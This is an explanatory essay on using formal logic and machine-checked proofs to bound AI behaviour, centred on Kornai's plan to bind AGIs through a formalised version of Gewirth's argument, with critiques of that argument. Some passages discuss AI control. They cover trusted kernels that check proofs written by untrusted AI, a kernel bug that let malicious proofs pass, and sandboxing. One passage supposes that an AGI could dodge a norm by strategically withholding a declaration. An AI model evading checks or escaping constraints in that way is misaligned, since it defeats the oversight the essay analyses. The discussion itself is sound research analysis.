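# Formal logic and automated theorem proving for bounding the impact of AI systems

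## What it means to prove a limit on an AI system

Formal logic studies which statements follow from which, in artificial languages with rules exact enough for a machine to apply. Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds such machines. It is about as old as AI. In 1954, Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube computer in Princeton to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and chip makers now use much stronger provers to verify the division circuits in their processors. Some researchers want to apply these tools to AI systems by writing formulas for what a system must not do and having a computer prove things about those formulas. Unlike testing, a proof covers every situation that the formulas describe, including ones nobody has tried.

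What such a proof establishes varies a good deal from one proposal to another, and a small example is enough to bring out the differences. A hospital has a delivery robot that carries medicines and linen. There is one ward that the robot must not enter, for the following reason:

- The robot must not enter any ward that houses an infectious patient.
- Ward 3 houses an infectious patient.
- So the robot must not enter Ward 3.

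### Validity, soundness and consistency

The first two sentences are premises and the last is the conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if there is no case in which they are all true and the conclusion is not (the Open Logic Project's *The scope of logic*, a chapter of the textbook *forall x* by Magnus, Button and colleagues, 2025). An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. A counterexample is a case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is not. Without the premise about the patient, the argument has a counterexample in which Ward 3 is empty, the general rule still holds, and nothing bars the robot from going in.

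A valid argument can have false premises. If the patient in Ward 3 went home this morning, the argument is still valid, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to keep the robot out. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Logic can show that the argument is valid, but it takes a laboratory test to show whether the patient is infectious. Logicians also call a system of proof rules "sound" if everything the rules prove is valid.

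Sentences are consistent if there is some case in which they are all true together. Suppose the robot's instructions have grown over the years and now include these four sentences: the robot delivers to every ward that places an order; delivering to a ward means entering it; Ward 3 has placed an order; the robot never enters Ward 3. No case makes all four true. An argument with inconsistent premises is always valid, because no case can make its premises true and its conclusion false (the Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions* includes this as an exercise). A computer can therefore prove from these four sentences that the robot stays out of Ward 3, that it enters Ward 3, and that every route in the building is safe, so a proof from inconsistent instructions is worthless even if every step is correct.

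### Necessity in a model with three worlds

A limit concerns what can happen as well as what does happen. Logicians write □A for "necessarily A" and ◇A for "possibly A", and define both using a possible-worlds model. The Open Logic Project's *Semantics for ML* (ML is modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility) describes the three parts of such a model: a collection of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds are possible from each world, and an assignment of true or false to each basic sentence at each world. The worlds can be the stages of a process, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* explains, and for the robot they can be places.

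Suppose there are three worlds: Store, Corridor and Ward. Arrows mark the moves the robot can make in one step. They run in both directions between Store and Corridor, and between Corridor and Ward. The only basic sentence is W, "the robot is in the ward", which is true at Ward and false at the other two. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world that an arrow leads to from it, and ◇A is true if A is true at one or more of those worlds.

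At Store, "not W" is true. The only arrow from Store leads to Corridor, where W is false, so □(not W) is also true at Store. The arrows from Corridor lead to Store and to Ward. W is true at Ward, so at Corridor □(not W) is false and ◇W is true. For □□(not W) to be true at Store, □(not W) would have to be true at Corridor, so □□(not W) is false at Store even though □(not W) is true there. This means that the robot cannot enter the ward on its next move from Store but can on the one after.

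Suppose the hospital locks the ward door, which deletes the arrow from Corridor to Ward. From Store the robot can now reach only Corridor and Store, so it can never enter the ward. An induction axiom in dynamic logic, a modal logic of actions, lets us prove this without checking the infinitely many possible routes. If a statement is true now, and if after any number of moves its truth guarantees that it is still true one move later, then it is true after every number of moves. The statement "the robot is outside the ward" meets both conditions when the door is locked, but fails the second when the door is unlocked, because the robot can then move from Corridor into the ward.

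Logics of obligation use the same kind of model to interpret "ought". However, they can't allow the inference from □A ("A ought to be true") to A, because what ought to be true may not be (*Modal Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Provers, model finders and proof assistants

An automated theorem prover takes in premises and a conjecture and searches for a proof of the conjecture from those premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* lists three ways the search can end: the program finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of resources. If it runs out of resources, the conjecture remains open. The robot's engineers may have forgotten a premise, or the program may have needed only another minute to find the proof.

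A model finder looks for a situation in which all the formulas it is given are true. If it finds one for the hospital's instructions, the instructions are consistent. The engineers can also give it their premises together with the negation of the conclusion, and then any situation it finds is a counterexample. If they had left out the sentence about the infectious patient, it would produce a situation in which Ward 3 is empty and the robot may enter, which points fairly directly to the missing premise.

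A proof assistant takes definitions, a statement and a proof that a person or an AI system has written. A small core program, the kernel, checks the proof and either accepts the statement as a theorem or rejects it. In practice, proof assistants come bundled with automated provers and model finders. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which can call a range of automated provers and has two model finders, Nitpick and Nunchaku.

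Whether a tool is guaranteed to give an answer depends on the logic. A logic is decidable if some program can determine, for every formula and in finitely many steps, whether the formula is valid. The logic of boxes and diamonds above is decidable. First-order logic, which adds phrases such as "every ward" and "some patient", is undecidable. So is higher-order logic (HOL), the logic Isabelle/HOL is named after, which can also quantify over properties and functions. Benzmüller and colleagues reply to sceptics that HOL has decidable fragments and that undecidability was often not a problem in their case studies.

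### Why the author of a proof does not matter

Finding a proof may take ingenuity, luck or a great deal of computing power, but a program can check one by confirming that each step is an instance of one of a small number of rules. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes two ways to exploit this. A system that meets the de Bruijn criterion stores the whole proof in low-level form, so a sceptic who completely distrusts the proof's source can write their own checker and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. The LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised when memory was scarce, stores no proofs. Instead, only the kernel can create theorems, and it must do so by applying the rules. A sceptic must therefore trust the kernel, since there is no stored proof to check independently.

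Under both designs, the hospital could let an untrusted AI system write the proof that the robot stays out of the ward. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe this arrangement as a small trusted checker paired with untrusted search by a human or an AI. The reference manual of Lean, another proof assistant, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk uses, it recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment, then using a separate tool to rebuild the proof in isolation, replay it through the kernel and confirm that it proves the requested theorem.

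Kernels are programs and have bugs. Lean's release notes of July 2026 report a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including false ones. The remedy is to check proofs with more than one kernel. Several people have independently written kernels for Lean in different programming languages. According to a Lean presentation of June 2026, a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

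### The specification and the trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on without proving it. This can be tiny for pure mathematics or self-contained code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proving machine-language programs safe, with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines of code. Those lines contain the logic, the checker and the "safety predicate", the formal definition of what counts as safe.

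That definition is the specification, the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. No checker can verify that it is the right one. If the definitions are wrong, Paulson writes, "the proofs mean nothing". He thinks this danger is greater for real-world problems than for mathematics, because a formal definition never matches real-world constraints exactly. Suppose the robot's specification is "the robot's position is never inside the outline of Ward 3", and "position" means the midpoint between the wheels. The proof would still hold if the robot parked at the threshold and reached in with its arm.

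Ordinary software that has been proved correct can still have bugs in parts nobody specified or in other software it relies on, and a recent case shows both. Ten AI agents wrote an implementation of the zlib compression library and proved it correct in Lean. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes describes looking for bugs in it and finding two, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack and was missed because nobody had written a specification for that part. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that executes the program, which had been assumed to be correct. A commenter on Hacker News rightly added that the runtime is separate from the kernel, which checks proofs, so the proofs were still valid.

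For a machine that moves around a building, the trusted base also has to include a world model, the formal description of the surroundings that the proof relies on. The robot's world model has to include at least the floor plan, the doors and the brakes.

### Four guarantees

People use the phrase "we have proved that the robot respects its limit" for four quite different claims.

The weakest claim is that *the norm follows from stated premises*. The argument about Ward 3 is an example. To rely on its proof, the hospital must assume that the checker works, that the formulas mean what the sentences mean, and that the premises are consistent. To assert the norm itself, the hospital must also accept the premises. None of these assumptions concerns how the robot behaves, so the proof would hold even if the robot were in Ward 3 now.

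Showing that *one proposed action complies with a norm* requires facts about the action. Benzmüller and colleagues describe an architecture in which a planner of any design suggests actions and a separate reasoner checks them against explicit norms before the system executes them. Suppose the planner suggests driving through door B, and the reasoner proves from the floor plan that door B leads to the pharmacy. The hospital must still assume that the floor plan is correct, that "drive through door B" describes what the motors will do, and that every command passes through the reasoner before it reaches the motors. It also needs a policy for when the prover runs out of time. The verdict covers only that action. "Accelerate towards the ward door" may comply because the robot is still in the corridor while it accelerates, but the action could leave the robot moving too fast to stop in time.

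The claim that *the system complies in every run* rules such surprises out, but only for runs in the model. It means that no sequence of events in the model brings the robot into the ward from any permitted starting point. The proof is typically an induction like the one for the locked door. It can include checks on single actions, provided the engineers also prove that every action the reasoner allows leaves the robot with another compliant one, such as braking in time. The hospital must still assume that the program in the proof is the program on the robot, and that the world model leaves out nothing that matters. If a porter wedges the ward door open, this adds an arrow that the model lacks, and the theorem no longer holds for the hospital even though it holds for the model. Computer security had the same problem on a large scale with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let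 programs get at data they should not see. Coopersmith (2026) recalled on a security mailing list that formal proofs were no defence because the processors did not behave as people's models assumed.

The most ambitious claim is that *any sufficiently rational agent will comply*. It has the form "for every x, if x is a rational agent, then x complies", and its advantage is that nobody needs to see the robot's program to prove it. If the hospital installs new and far more capable software, the engineers have to redo the proof about every run, but a theorem about rational agents would still apply as long as the new software is rational in the theorem's sense.

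The guarantee depends almost entirely on whether the robot is a rational agent. A controller that turns camera images into wheel speeds may not count as an agent, and the theorem doesn't cover one that reasons badly. The hospital must assume that the robot meets the definition and will continue to meet it, that it knows the room ahead is Ward 3, and that it acts on its conclusions. The last assumption is easy to overlook. A proof might show that a rational agent has to accept that it ought to stay out of the ward, but a further premise is needed to show that the agent will stay out. The definition of "rational" can supply that premise by including only agents that do what they accept they ought to do. But then someone has to show that this robot meets the stricter definition, which would probably require examining its internal workings.

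## Kornai's proposal: bind any rational agent by a theorem

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, wants a guarantee that covers every sufficiently rational agent. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as people. He takes his norm from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for their own purposes must respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as their own, or else contradict themselves. Gewirth calls such a being a prospective purposive agent (PPA) and the norm the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC). Kornai plans to turn Gewirth's argument, which leads from "I act for a purpose" to rights for every agent, into a proof that a machine can check. Any AGI able to follow the proof would then have to accept the norm, whatever its goals.

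Kornai aims for less than most work on machine ethics does. He wants only a rule strong enough to prevent catastrophe, and compares it to the doctor's "first, do no harm". The rule would not make an AGI benevolent, teach it human values, or settle what to do in every situation. If the proof works, he argues, it also refutes Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal) for every AGI that can understand the proof.

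### Trading precision for reliability

Kornai's approach, which he calls the method of bounds, replaces an exact answer with a cruder one that is harder to get wrong. In his example, someone who owns 1,000 books wants to keep 500 and wonders whether a computer could find the best selection by trying every one. The exact number of selections is 1000!/(500!)², which is tedious to calculate.

A lower bound is much easier. Each book either stays or goes, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which books to keep. If we sort these selections into 1,001 piles by the number of books kept, the pile for 500 is the largest, so it is bigger than the average pile, which contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰/1,001 selections. In general, there are more than 4ⁿ/(2n+1) ways to keep n books out of 2n.

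For 1,000 books the bound is about 10²⁹⁸. A processor that evaluates a billion selections a second would need 10²⁸⁹ seconds. Even at one operation per Planck time (about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which Kornai takes as the physical limit), it would need 10²⁵⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The true number of selections is about 25 times larger than the bound, but the bound is already large enough to rule out evaluating them all.

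The bound rules out trying every selection, but not finding the best one. If a library's value is the sum of its books' values, the owner can rank the books and keep the top half. A limit on one method does little to constrain an agent that can look for another. Kornai's better example is squaring the circle, or constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible, and the proof applies to any agent, whatever its goals and however often it rewrites its own code.

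### One error in 10⁶⁴ operations

In an appendix, Kornai estimates how reliable a guarantee against AGI would have to be. He borrows a rule of thumb from radiation safety, that man-made emissions should stay several orders of magnitude below the natural background. For the background, he uses the five great mass extinctions of the past half billion years, or one every 10⁸ years. He then imagines an AGI with its finger on a button that it might press by mistake. He says a processor at the physical limit performs at most 10⁵⁶ logic operations a year, which gives 10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations between one natural extinction and the next. The AGI may therefore make no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ operations, and a safety factor makes the limit stricter still.

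Kornai's figure of 10⁵⁶ operations a year is too high by a factor of about 170,000. A second contains about 1.9 × 10⁴³ Planck times and a year about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives 6 × 10⁵⁰ operations a year. The figure also conflicts with his other numbers. The library example implies a few times 10⁵¹ operations a year, and the slides of his talk *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025) equate 10⁶⁶ Planck times with 1.7 × 10¹⁵ years, or 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year. With the correct input, the appendix's requirement becomes at most one error in about 10⁵⁹ operations.

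Kornai next argues that no physical safety device could come near the required reliability and that only mathematics can. Physicists know their best-measured quantities to about 12 digits and the gravitational constant to only 4, and Kornai estimates that each further digit takes them at least two decades. The correction barely weakens this argument, because a gap of 47 orders of magnitude supports it about as well as a gap of 52. Even at the speed of an ordinary gigahertz processor, which performs around 10¹⁷ operations a year, the same reasoning would require one error in 10²⁵.

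The weak point is the comparison between the precision of a measurement, such as twelve digits, and how often something fails. A physical system's failure rate can be far smaller than the error in any measurement. The chance that 200 fair coins all land heads, for example, is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Engineers use the same effect when they add redundancy. If three processors each make an error once in 10²⁰ operations and the majority decides, a wrong result needs two simultaneous errors, which happens about three times in 10⁴⁰. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which real failures may not be. In a LessWrong thread about an early version of the paper, also titled *Bounding the impact of AGI*, a commenter recalled that the rare failures of computer chips tend to come all at once, as when a tree falls on the house and destroys the laptop, and wondered whether a failure rate per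 logical operation misses this.

A more basic problem with measuring safety per operation is that it treats the danger as a malfunction. An AGI whose goal involved getting rid of people could pursue it without a single faulty operation. A proof would not deliver the required rate anyway, because the AGI runs on hardware, and Kornai admits that a large enough gamma-ray burst can always reset part of its memory. He also writes that releasing AGIs is "no less risky than raising another human", which is very far from one failure in 10⁵⁹, though the case for a proof does not need that estimate.

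### Short proofs and long ones

Mathematicians make mistakes too. In 1873 William Shanks calculated π to 707 places, of which only the first 527 were correct. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it. Kornai counts Kempe's error and two long-hidden errors in physics among at most three million papers ever published in the two fields, and infers an error rate of at least one in a million papers. The true rate is surely much higher, since he did not search for other errors, but even this minimum is much worse than one part in 10¹². Kornai therefore wants short proofs that a machine has checked.

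His model is the first Sylow theorem, a result about groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set and obeys a few rules. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The theorem states that if a power of a prime number divides the size of a finite group, then the group has a subset of that size that is itself a group under the same operation. The clock has 12 hours, and 4, a power of 2, divides 12, so the theorem guarantees a group of four hours, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12.

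Kornai compares this with two much harder results. The Feit–Thompson theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of members is "solvable", which roughly means that it breaks down into pieces of the simplest type. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the pieces from which finite groups are built. His figures, as of 2014, are these:

| Result | Written proof | Machine-checked proof |
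|---|---|---|
| First Sylow theorem | Short enough for any student of the subject | 350 lines; two people, two weeks |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 255 pages | About 170,000 lines; 15 people, six years, many of them part-time |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 20,000 pages by some 100 people | None in sight |

Kornai illustrates the difference with a bet. A superior intelligence that knows the answer invites you into a room with everyone you can persuade to join you. If the proof is free of errors, each of you gets $100, and if it isn't, you all die. He expects few people to accept the bet for the classification, whose proof only a couple of hundred people can judge, most of whom helped to write it. He thinks nearly everyone who knows the proof of Sylow's theorem would accept the bet for that theorem.

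The line counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Rideau and Théry (2006), in *Formalising Sylow's theorems in Coq*, report doing the work in a couple of weeks on top of an existing library, which the 350 lines can hardly include. The 170,000 lines for Feit–Thompson probably do include the libraries that Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues (2013), in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, developed for that proof. A post in *blow-up factor*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, quotes the team's figure of about 40,000 lines for the roughly 250 pages of its two main sources. On that count, the longer proof is about a hundred times the length of the shorter one, instead of nearly five hundred.

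Proof length also probably matters less when a machine does the checking. The same small kernel checks 350 lines and 170,000 lines by the same rules. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions, and Gonthier and colleagues provide a file containing only these for Feit–Thompson. In the early version of his paper, Kornai demanded a proof "short enough to be verifiable by humans" and thought it unwise to let an AI's friendliness depend on the four-colour theorem. One reader in the LessWrong thread called the demand naive.

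Shortness does have another advantage for Kornai's purpose, because people have to agree on the premises and an AGI has to find the argument compelling. Unlike Sylow's, Gewirth's argument is long. It takes up 380 pages, and the skeleton version by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld takes 60. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) has since presented the formal proof that Kornai called for, and Benzmüller and colleagues mention that automated provers helped find and fix some minor flaws in the argument along the way.

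### What a theorem can stop an agent from doing

After introducing Sylow's theorem, Kornai remarks that he has, in a small way, already reached his goal, because every future AGI has to respect the theorem. However far an AGI surpasses us, it can't build a group whose size is divisible by 9 but which has no subgroup of size 9. He thinks all that remains is to bind AGIs to ethical principles in the same way.

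Kornai gives a second example to show that such arguments work outside mathematics. Thomas Aquinas held that even God cannot create a mountain without creating a valley. Kornai defines a mountain as land higher than the land around it, so whoever makes a mountain also makes some lower land, which is the valley. The example also shows how much such arguments depend on definitions. A volcano that rises from a flat plain has lower land all around it, but few people would call the plain a valley.

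The analogy between Sylow's theorem and a moral principle fails on the most important point, because an agent can violate a moral principle but not a theorem. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has to divide 13 sealed crates into two equal loads. It will fail whether or not it knows any arithmetic. But it can accept a proof that it ought to stay out of Ward 3 and still go in, since breaking a norm does not make the norm false. If Gewirth is right, no agent can consistently deny the PGC, but an agent can still violate the PGC without denying it.

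Kornai acknowledges this gap. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can carry on as before. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is mild and that people live with it all the time, as when they eat cheesecake while thinking they shouldn't. Good intentions may not be enough either. The inventor of freon could not have foreseen all its consequences, and an AGI that means to respect other agents must first recognise that humans are among them.

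### Three reasons to hope for obedience

Kornai first answers that self-contradiction does more harm than it seems to. Kierkegaard, a devout Christian, and Sartre, an atheist, both thought that people at odds with themselves live in despair, and that hardly anything worse can happen to a person. But despair is a human affliction, and Kornai gives no reason to expect it in software. He himself notes that engineers can design systems that do not crash when their data are inconsistent, which suggests that a contradiction may do a machine very little harm. He also thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build AGIs that never suffer from inner conflict, and he regards self-deception as a real danger. He recommends research, for example on systems that run processes with incompatible goals or processes whose existence the systems deny.

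He also expects AGIs to keep each other in check. E. J. Bond, one of Gewirth's critics, complained that the argument reduces moral evil to logical error, which Kornai readily accepts. If wickedness is a form of incompetence, the more competent AGIs will restrain the less competent ones, as people tend to do among themselves. Gewirth's reasoning would not have swayed Attila the Hun, but a more powerful intelligence that accepted the PGC could restrain him.

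This works only if the agents that reason best are also the most powerful, and one of Kornai's own examples counts against that. A person who cares only about winning can beat a far stronger chess program by feeding it false moves or tampering with its arithmetic. Kornai replies that an AGI would be much harder to fool. Still, the better reasoner evidently isn't always the one in control. The powerful agents must also act on the norm they accept, and whether they would is the question at issue. And if only one AGI were dominant, nobody could restrain it.

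Finally, Kornai hopes for a further theorem that would give AGIs that respect the PGC an evolutionary advantage. He calls it "son of Lindström", after Per Lindström's result that no logic stronger than first-order logic keeps two of its most useful properties. In Kornai's terms, one deductive system is ahead of another if it can prove more from the same premises. For example, intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, is behind the system formed by adding Peirce's formula, ((p → q) → p) → p. The theorem would state that no system can be ahead of one that proves the PGC unless it proves the PGC too. An AGI that wanted to exempt itself from the norm would then have to reason with a weaker system than its rivals.

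Whether the theorem holds depends on what "more" means. If it means "everything the other system proves, and something else besides", the theorem is trivially true, because "everything" already includes the PGC. But an AGI that discards the premises of the PGC and adds powerful new axioms for mathematics is then not at a disadvantage, since neither system proves everything the other does. If "more" means "more of what is useful", that AGI may well prove more, and the theorem is false. Kornai's argument has the best chance of working in the case he himself singles out as critical, in which the PGC follows from logic alone. With no premises to discard, an AGI could escape the PGC only by giving up logic that it needs for everything else.

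Even then the theorem would fall short. Fitness depends on speed, energy and resources as well as on deductive power, and exploiting the weak can increase it. More importantly, an AGI that proves the PGC and ignores it has exactly the same deductive power as one that proves the PGC and obeys it, so a ranking of deductive systems can't place the obedient one higher. Kornai calls these ideas speculative. He writes that without the theorem, formalising Gewirth's argument amounts to studying how to design AGIs that submit to ethical reasoning voluntarily. That is a sensible goal, but it again leaves designers to make sure that their AGI acts on the norms it accepts.

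### *Safety without alignment*

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, turn the proposal into an engineering plan. They object to alignment, by which they mean training AI systems to conform to human values, because they think people disagree too much about values to provide a clear target. They also argue that an agent gets better at evading outside constraints as it improves, so safety should rest on its ability to reason, which gets stronger at the same time. They promise a "safety dividend" instead of the usual "alignment tax" (the performance a system loses by being made safe), because a more rational system would be both more capable and safer. This promise depends on the same step from accepting a norm to obeying it.

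They begin with five problems that any safe system should at least be able to think through in words:

- The cheesecake problem is to weigh short-term benefits against long-term harm, as when a doctor considers giving opiates to a patient in pain.
- In the vectorial preference problem, the benefits and harms have no common scale. A treatment may help the lungs and damage the kidneys.
- The common ground problem concerns two parties who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. One parent believes in the most expensive private school and the other in free public education, and a poor private school at half the price would satisfy neither.
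- The imperfect world problem is to stay safe when people make mistakes or the surroundings are in disorder.
- Hume's problem, named after David Hume's dictum that reason is the slave of the passions, is whether a system's reasoning or its drives should have the last word.

Their example for the imperfect world problem is a short program by ChatGPT that should delete every file in one directory that also appears in another. The program compares the files' full paths, including the directory names, so for two ordinary separate directories it usually finds no matches and deletes nothing. They call it correct but point out that it is unsafe if the user names the same directory twice, because it then deletes everything. Three experts on formal reasoning missed the more basic fault in a program of about twenty lines, which is a fair argument for machine-checked proofs.

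Kornai and colleagues propose hybrid systems in which a neural network supplies intuition and drives, a theorem prover supplies strict deduction, and the two exchange information. They don't know which part should be in charge, so they want to try different arrangements in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the system can act only through theorem provers and output only verified proofs. The system could not manufacture anything, and its access to outside information would be restricted. Kornai and colleagues would translate the exchange between the two parts into a small vocabulary of basic concepts to keep it intelligible. In this vocabulary, pain is a bad sensation caused by injury, and they suggest that an abnormal voltage or a memory error could count as injury.

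Almost all of this was only a plan in 2023. Kornai and colleagues report no working hybrid and no experiments, and they ask security experts to help connect such a system to its own memory management. They propose measuring progress with four series of tasks, from manipulating formulas through word problems and classical theorem proving to moral reasoning. They offer the five problems as a starting point for the last series, although these have no generally accepted solutions.

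The sandbox would provide a different kind of safety from the one Kornai set out to find. As long as the system can only prove theorems, its confinement makes it harmless, with or without the PGC. In 2014 Kornai argued that no interlock could restrain an AGI, and the 2023 plan is consistent with this because it admits only specialised systems whose abilities the experimenters can measure. The PGC would have to restrain a more general system later, after somebody lets it out.

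In his 2025 talk, Kornai says that an agent binds itself to the PGC by declaring that it can set its own goals and can reason. He adds that developers generally train current language models not to admit that they can set goals. If the norm depends on the declaration, developers can exempt a model by training it not to make the declaration, and an AGI that understood Gewirth's argument would have a reason not to make it either. In 2014, Kornai based the norm on what an agent can do, which avoids this problem but requires someone other than the agent to establish that it is an agent.

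## Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

Kornai's plan depends on an argument that philosophers have disputed since Gewirth published it in *Reason and Morality* in 1978. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, many philosophers of the time thought moral statements expressed attitudes and could not be proved, and others thought moral values were relative to a culture. Gewirth rejected both views and wanted the PGC to hold for every agent, whatever their desires or culture.

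Under the PGC, every agent must respect, in Gewirth's words, "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". Recipients are the people an action affects. Generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being, which Gewirth thinks all successful action requires.

### The steps of the argument

Suppose Ruth wants to win her town's chess tournament on Saturday, and her main rival is Carl. Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth for decades, numbered the steps of the argument in a book of 1991, and *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* lists the main ones. Ruth would put them like this:

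- (1) I am taking part, by my own choice, in order to win.
- (2) Winning is good.
- (3) I need my freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
- (4) So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
- (5) So I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being, even if nobody else has one to theirs.
- (13) So every prospective purposive agent has a claim right to their freedom and well-being.

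The missing numbers belong to the move from Ruth to everyone else.

Step 1 makes Ruth a PPA, meaning that she controls her behaviour by her own unforced choice, knows the relevant circumstances and has a purpose. In *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, going to the fridge because you want orange juice is enough to make you a purposive agent.

"Good" in step 2 means worth achieving by whatever standard the agent uses. A burglar regards a break-in as good in this sense, and so does a glutton who knows that his dinner is bad for him. Ruth does not have to think winning is admirable or even sensible.

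In step 3, freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Carl could take it from Ruth by locking her in or lying to her about where the tournament is, and she could also lose it through addiction. Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being is life, health and mental balance, together with the food and shelter that sustain them. Nonsubtractive well-being is whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as safety from theft, slander and broken promises. Additive well-being is whatever makes those abilities grow, such as education, self-esteem and income. Ruth could win a chess tournament without much nonsubtractive or additive well-being, but Gewirth counts a good as necessary if agents who lack it are generally unlikely to succeed.

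A claim right is a right that gives other people duties. If Ruth has one, Carl ought at least not to interfere. In step 5 Gewirth calls the right "prudential", because Ruth bases it only on her own needs as an agent. He thinks it becomes a moral right in step 13, where she has to take the interests of other agents into account.

### Reasoning from the agent's point of view

Gewirth calls his procedure the dialectically necessary method. Each step states something that Ruth must accept because she is an agent, rather than a fact about her from outside. He does this because of Hume's law, which holds that no "ought" follows from an "is", so the fact that Ruth needs food does not entail that anyone ought to feed her. Gewirth starts from a value judgement that Ruth makes simply by acting, and works out what else it commits her to. He can use only judgements that no agent can avoid, since otherwise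 an agent could escape the conclusion by changing her mind.

The conclusion therefore also holds only from the agent's point of view. If every step works, Gewirth has proved that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, but not that they actually have them. He thinks the difference has no practical importance, because what a rational agent ought to do is whatever she must logically accept that she ought to do. Step 2 gives some reason to doubt this, since Ruth has to regard winning as good while she is trying to win, even if it isn't.

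If Ruth rejected the conclusion, her mistake might not be purely logical. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, a retrospect from about 2016, Beyleveld writes that the argument involves more than deductive and inductive logic. In his view, someone who rejects one of its "oughts" misunderstands what it is to be an agent, and he regrets having sometimes written "logically required" in 1991. If he is right, the PGC does not follow from logic alone, though Kornai would like it to.

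### How much freedom an agent must value

Most critics attack the later steps of Gewirth's argument. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, objects to an earlier one, the claim that every agent must value a broad freedom to pursue all sorts of purposes. His example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing rituals. Zeke needs the freedom to worship Baal but not the freedom to worship Marduk. If Baal cares only that human bodies make the right movements, Zeke may not even need the freedom to choose Baal. He could be content to let the priests control his movements through electrodes in his brain, which would also protect him from weakness of will.

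Zeke may not have to value his life either. Some purposes are worth staying alive for, such as giving one's children a good start. Others matter only while one is alive, such as Regan's example of eating at every three-star restaurant in France. If Zeke thinks of his worship as the second kind of purpose, he has no reason to prolong his life for it.

Beyleveld answers that freedom is a general capacity, so Ruth would use the same freedom to join a choir as to enter the tournament. Regan grants that this has some plausibility for a person's inner power of choice, but says it has none for freedom from interference by others, because a town can permit chess and ban choirs.

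*Williams' False Dilemma* (Beyleveld 2013) later makes the commitment conditional. Ruth ought to defend her freedom and well-being unless she is willing to accept damage to her general ability to act. This deals with the electrodes and with suicide, because people can waive their own rights, but it doesn't show that Zeke had to claim the wider freedom. An argument about every agent has to cover fanatics like Zeke, even though few people are as single-minded and some of Regan's first listeners thought a small adjustment would answer him. Kornai would also need the argument to cover an AGI with a single goal.

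### From a need to a right

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth argues by contradiction that Ruth must claim a right to freedom and well-being because she needs them. Ruth accepts "I must have freedom and well-being". If she denies that she has a right to them, she must also deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering, since rights go together with duties. Then she has to accept that they may interfere, and so that it is permissible for her not to have freedom and well-being, which contradicts what she accepted.

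Martin Golding, one of the critics Gewirth is answering, doubts that there is a contradiction. He thinks the "must" expresses a need, while the "may" expresses a moral permission. For example, it can be true both that Ruth must have £10 to enter the tournament and that her friends may refuse to lend it to her. Beyleveld attributes a similar objection to Kai Nielsen's essay in *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, a 1984 collection of critical essays edited by Edward Regis.

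Gewirth replies that his "must" is more than a remark about means and ends, because Ruth endorses and demands her own freedom. He adds that the "must" and the "may" use the same standard, which is what Ruth needs in order to be an agent. Interference is not permissible by that standard.

This preserves the contradiction but leaves Ruth with a fairly weak right. If the standard is what Ruth requires, then "Carl may not interfere" means only that interference conflicts with Ruth's requirements. Carl can agree with that and interfere anyway. Course notes from Pomona College define a prudential right in much this way, as a statement of what a person needs others to do to accomplish her aims. Gewirth means something stronger, that other people *owe* Ruth their non-interference, and her need alone doesn't establish that.

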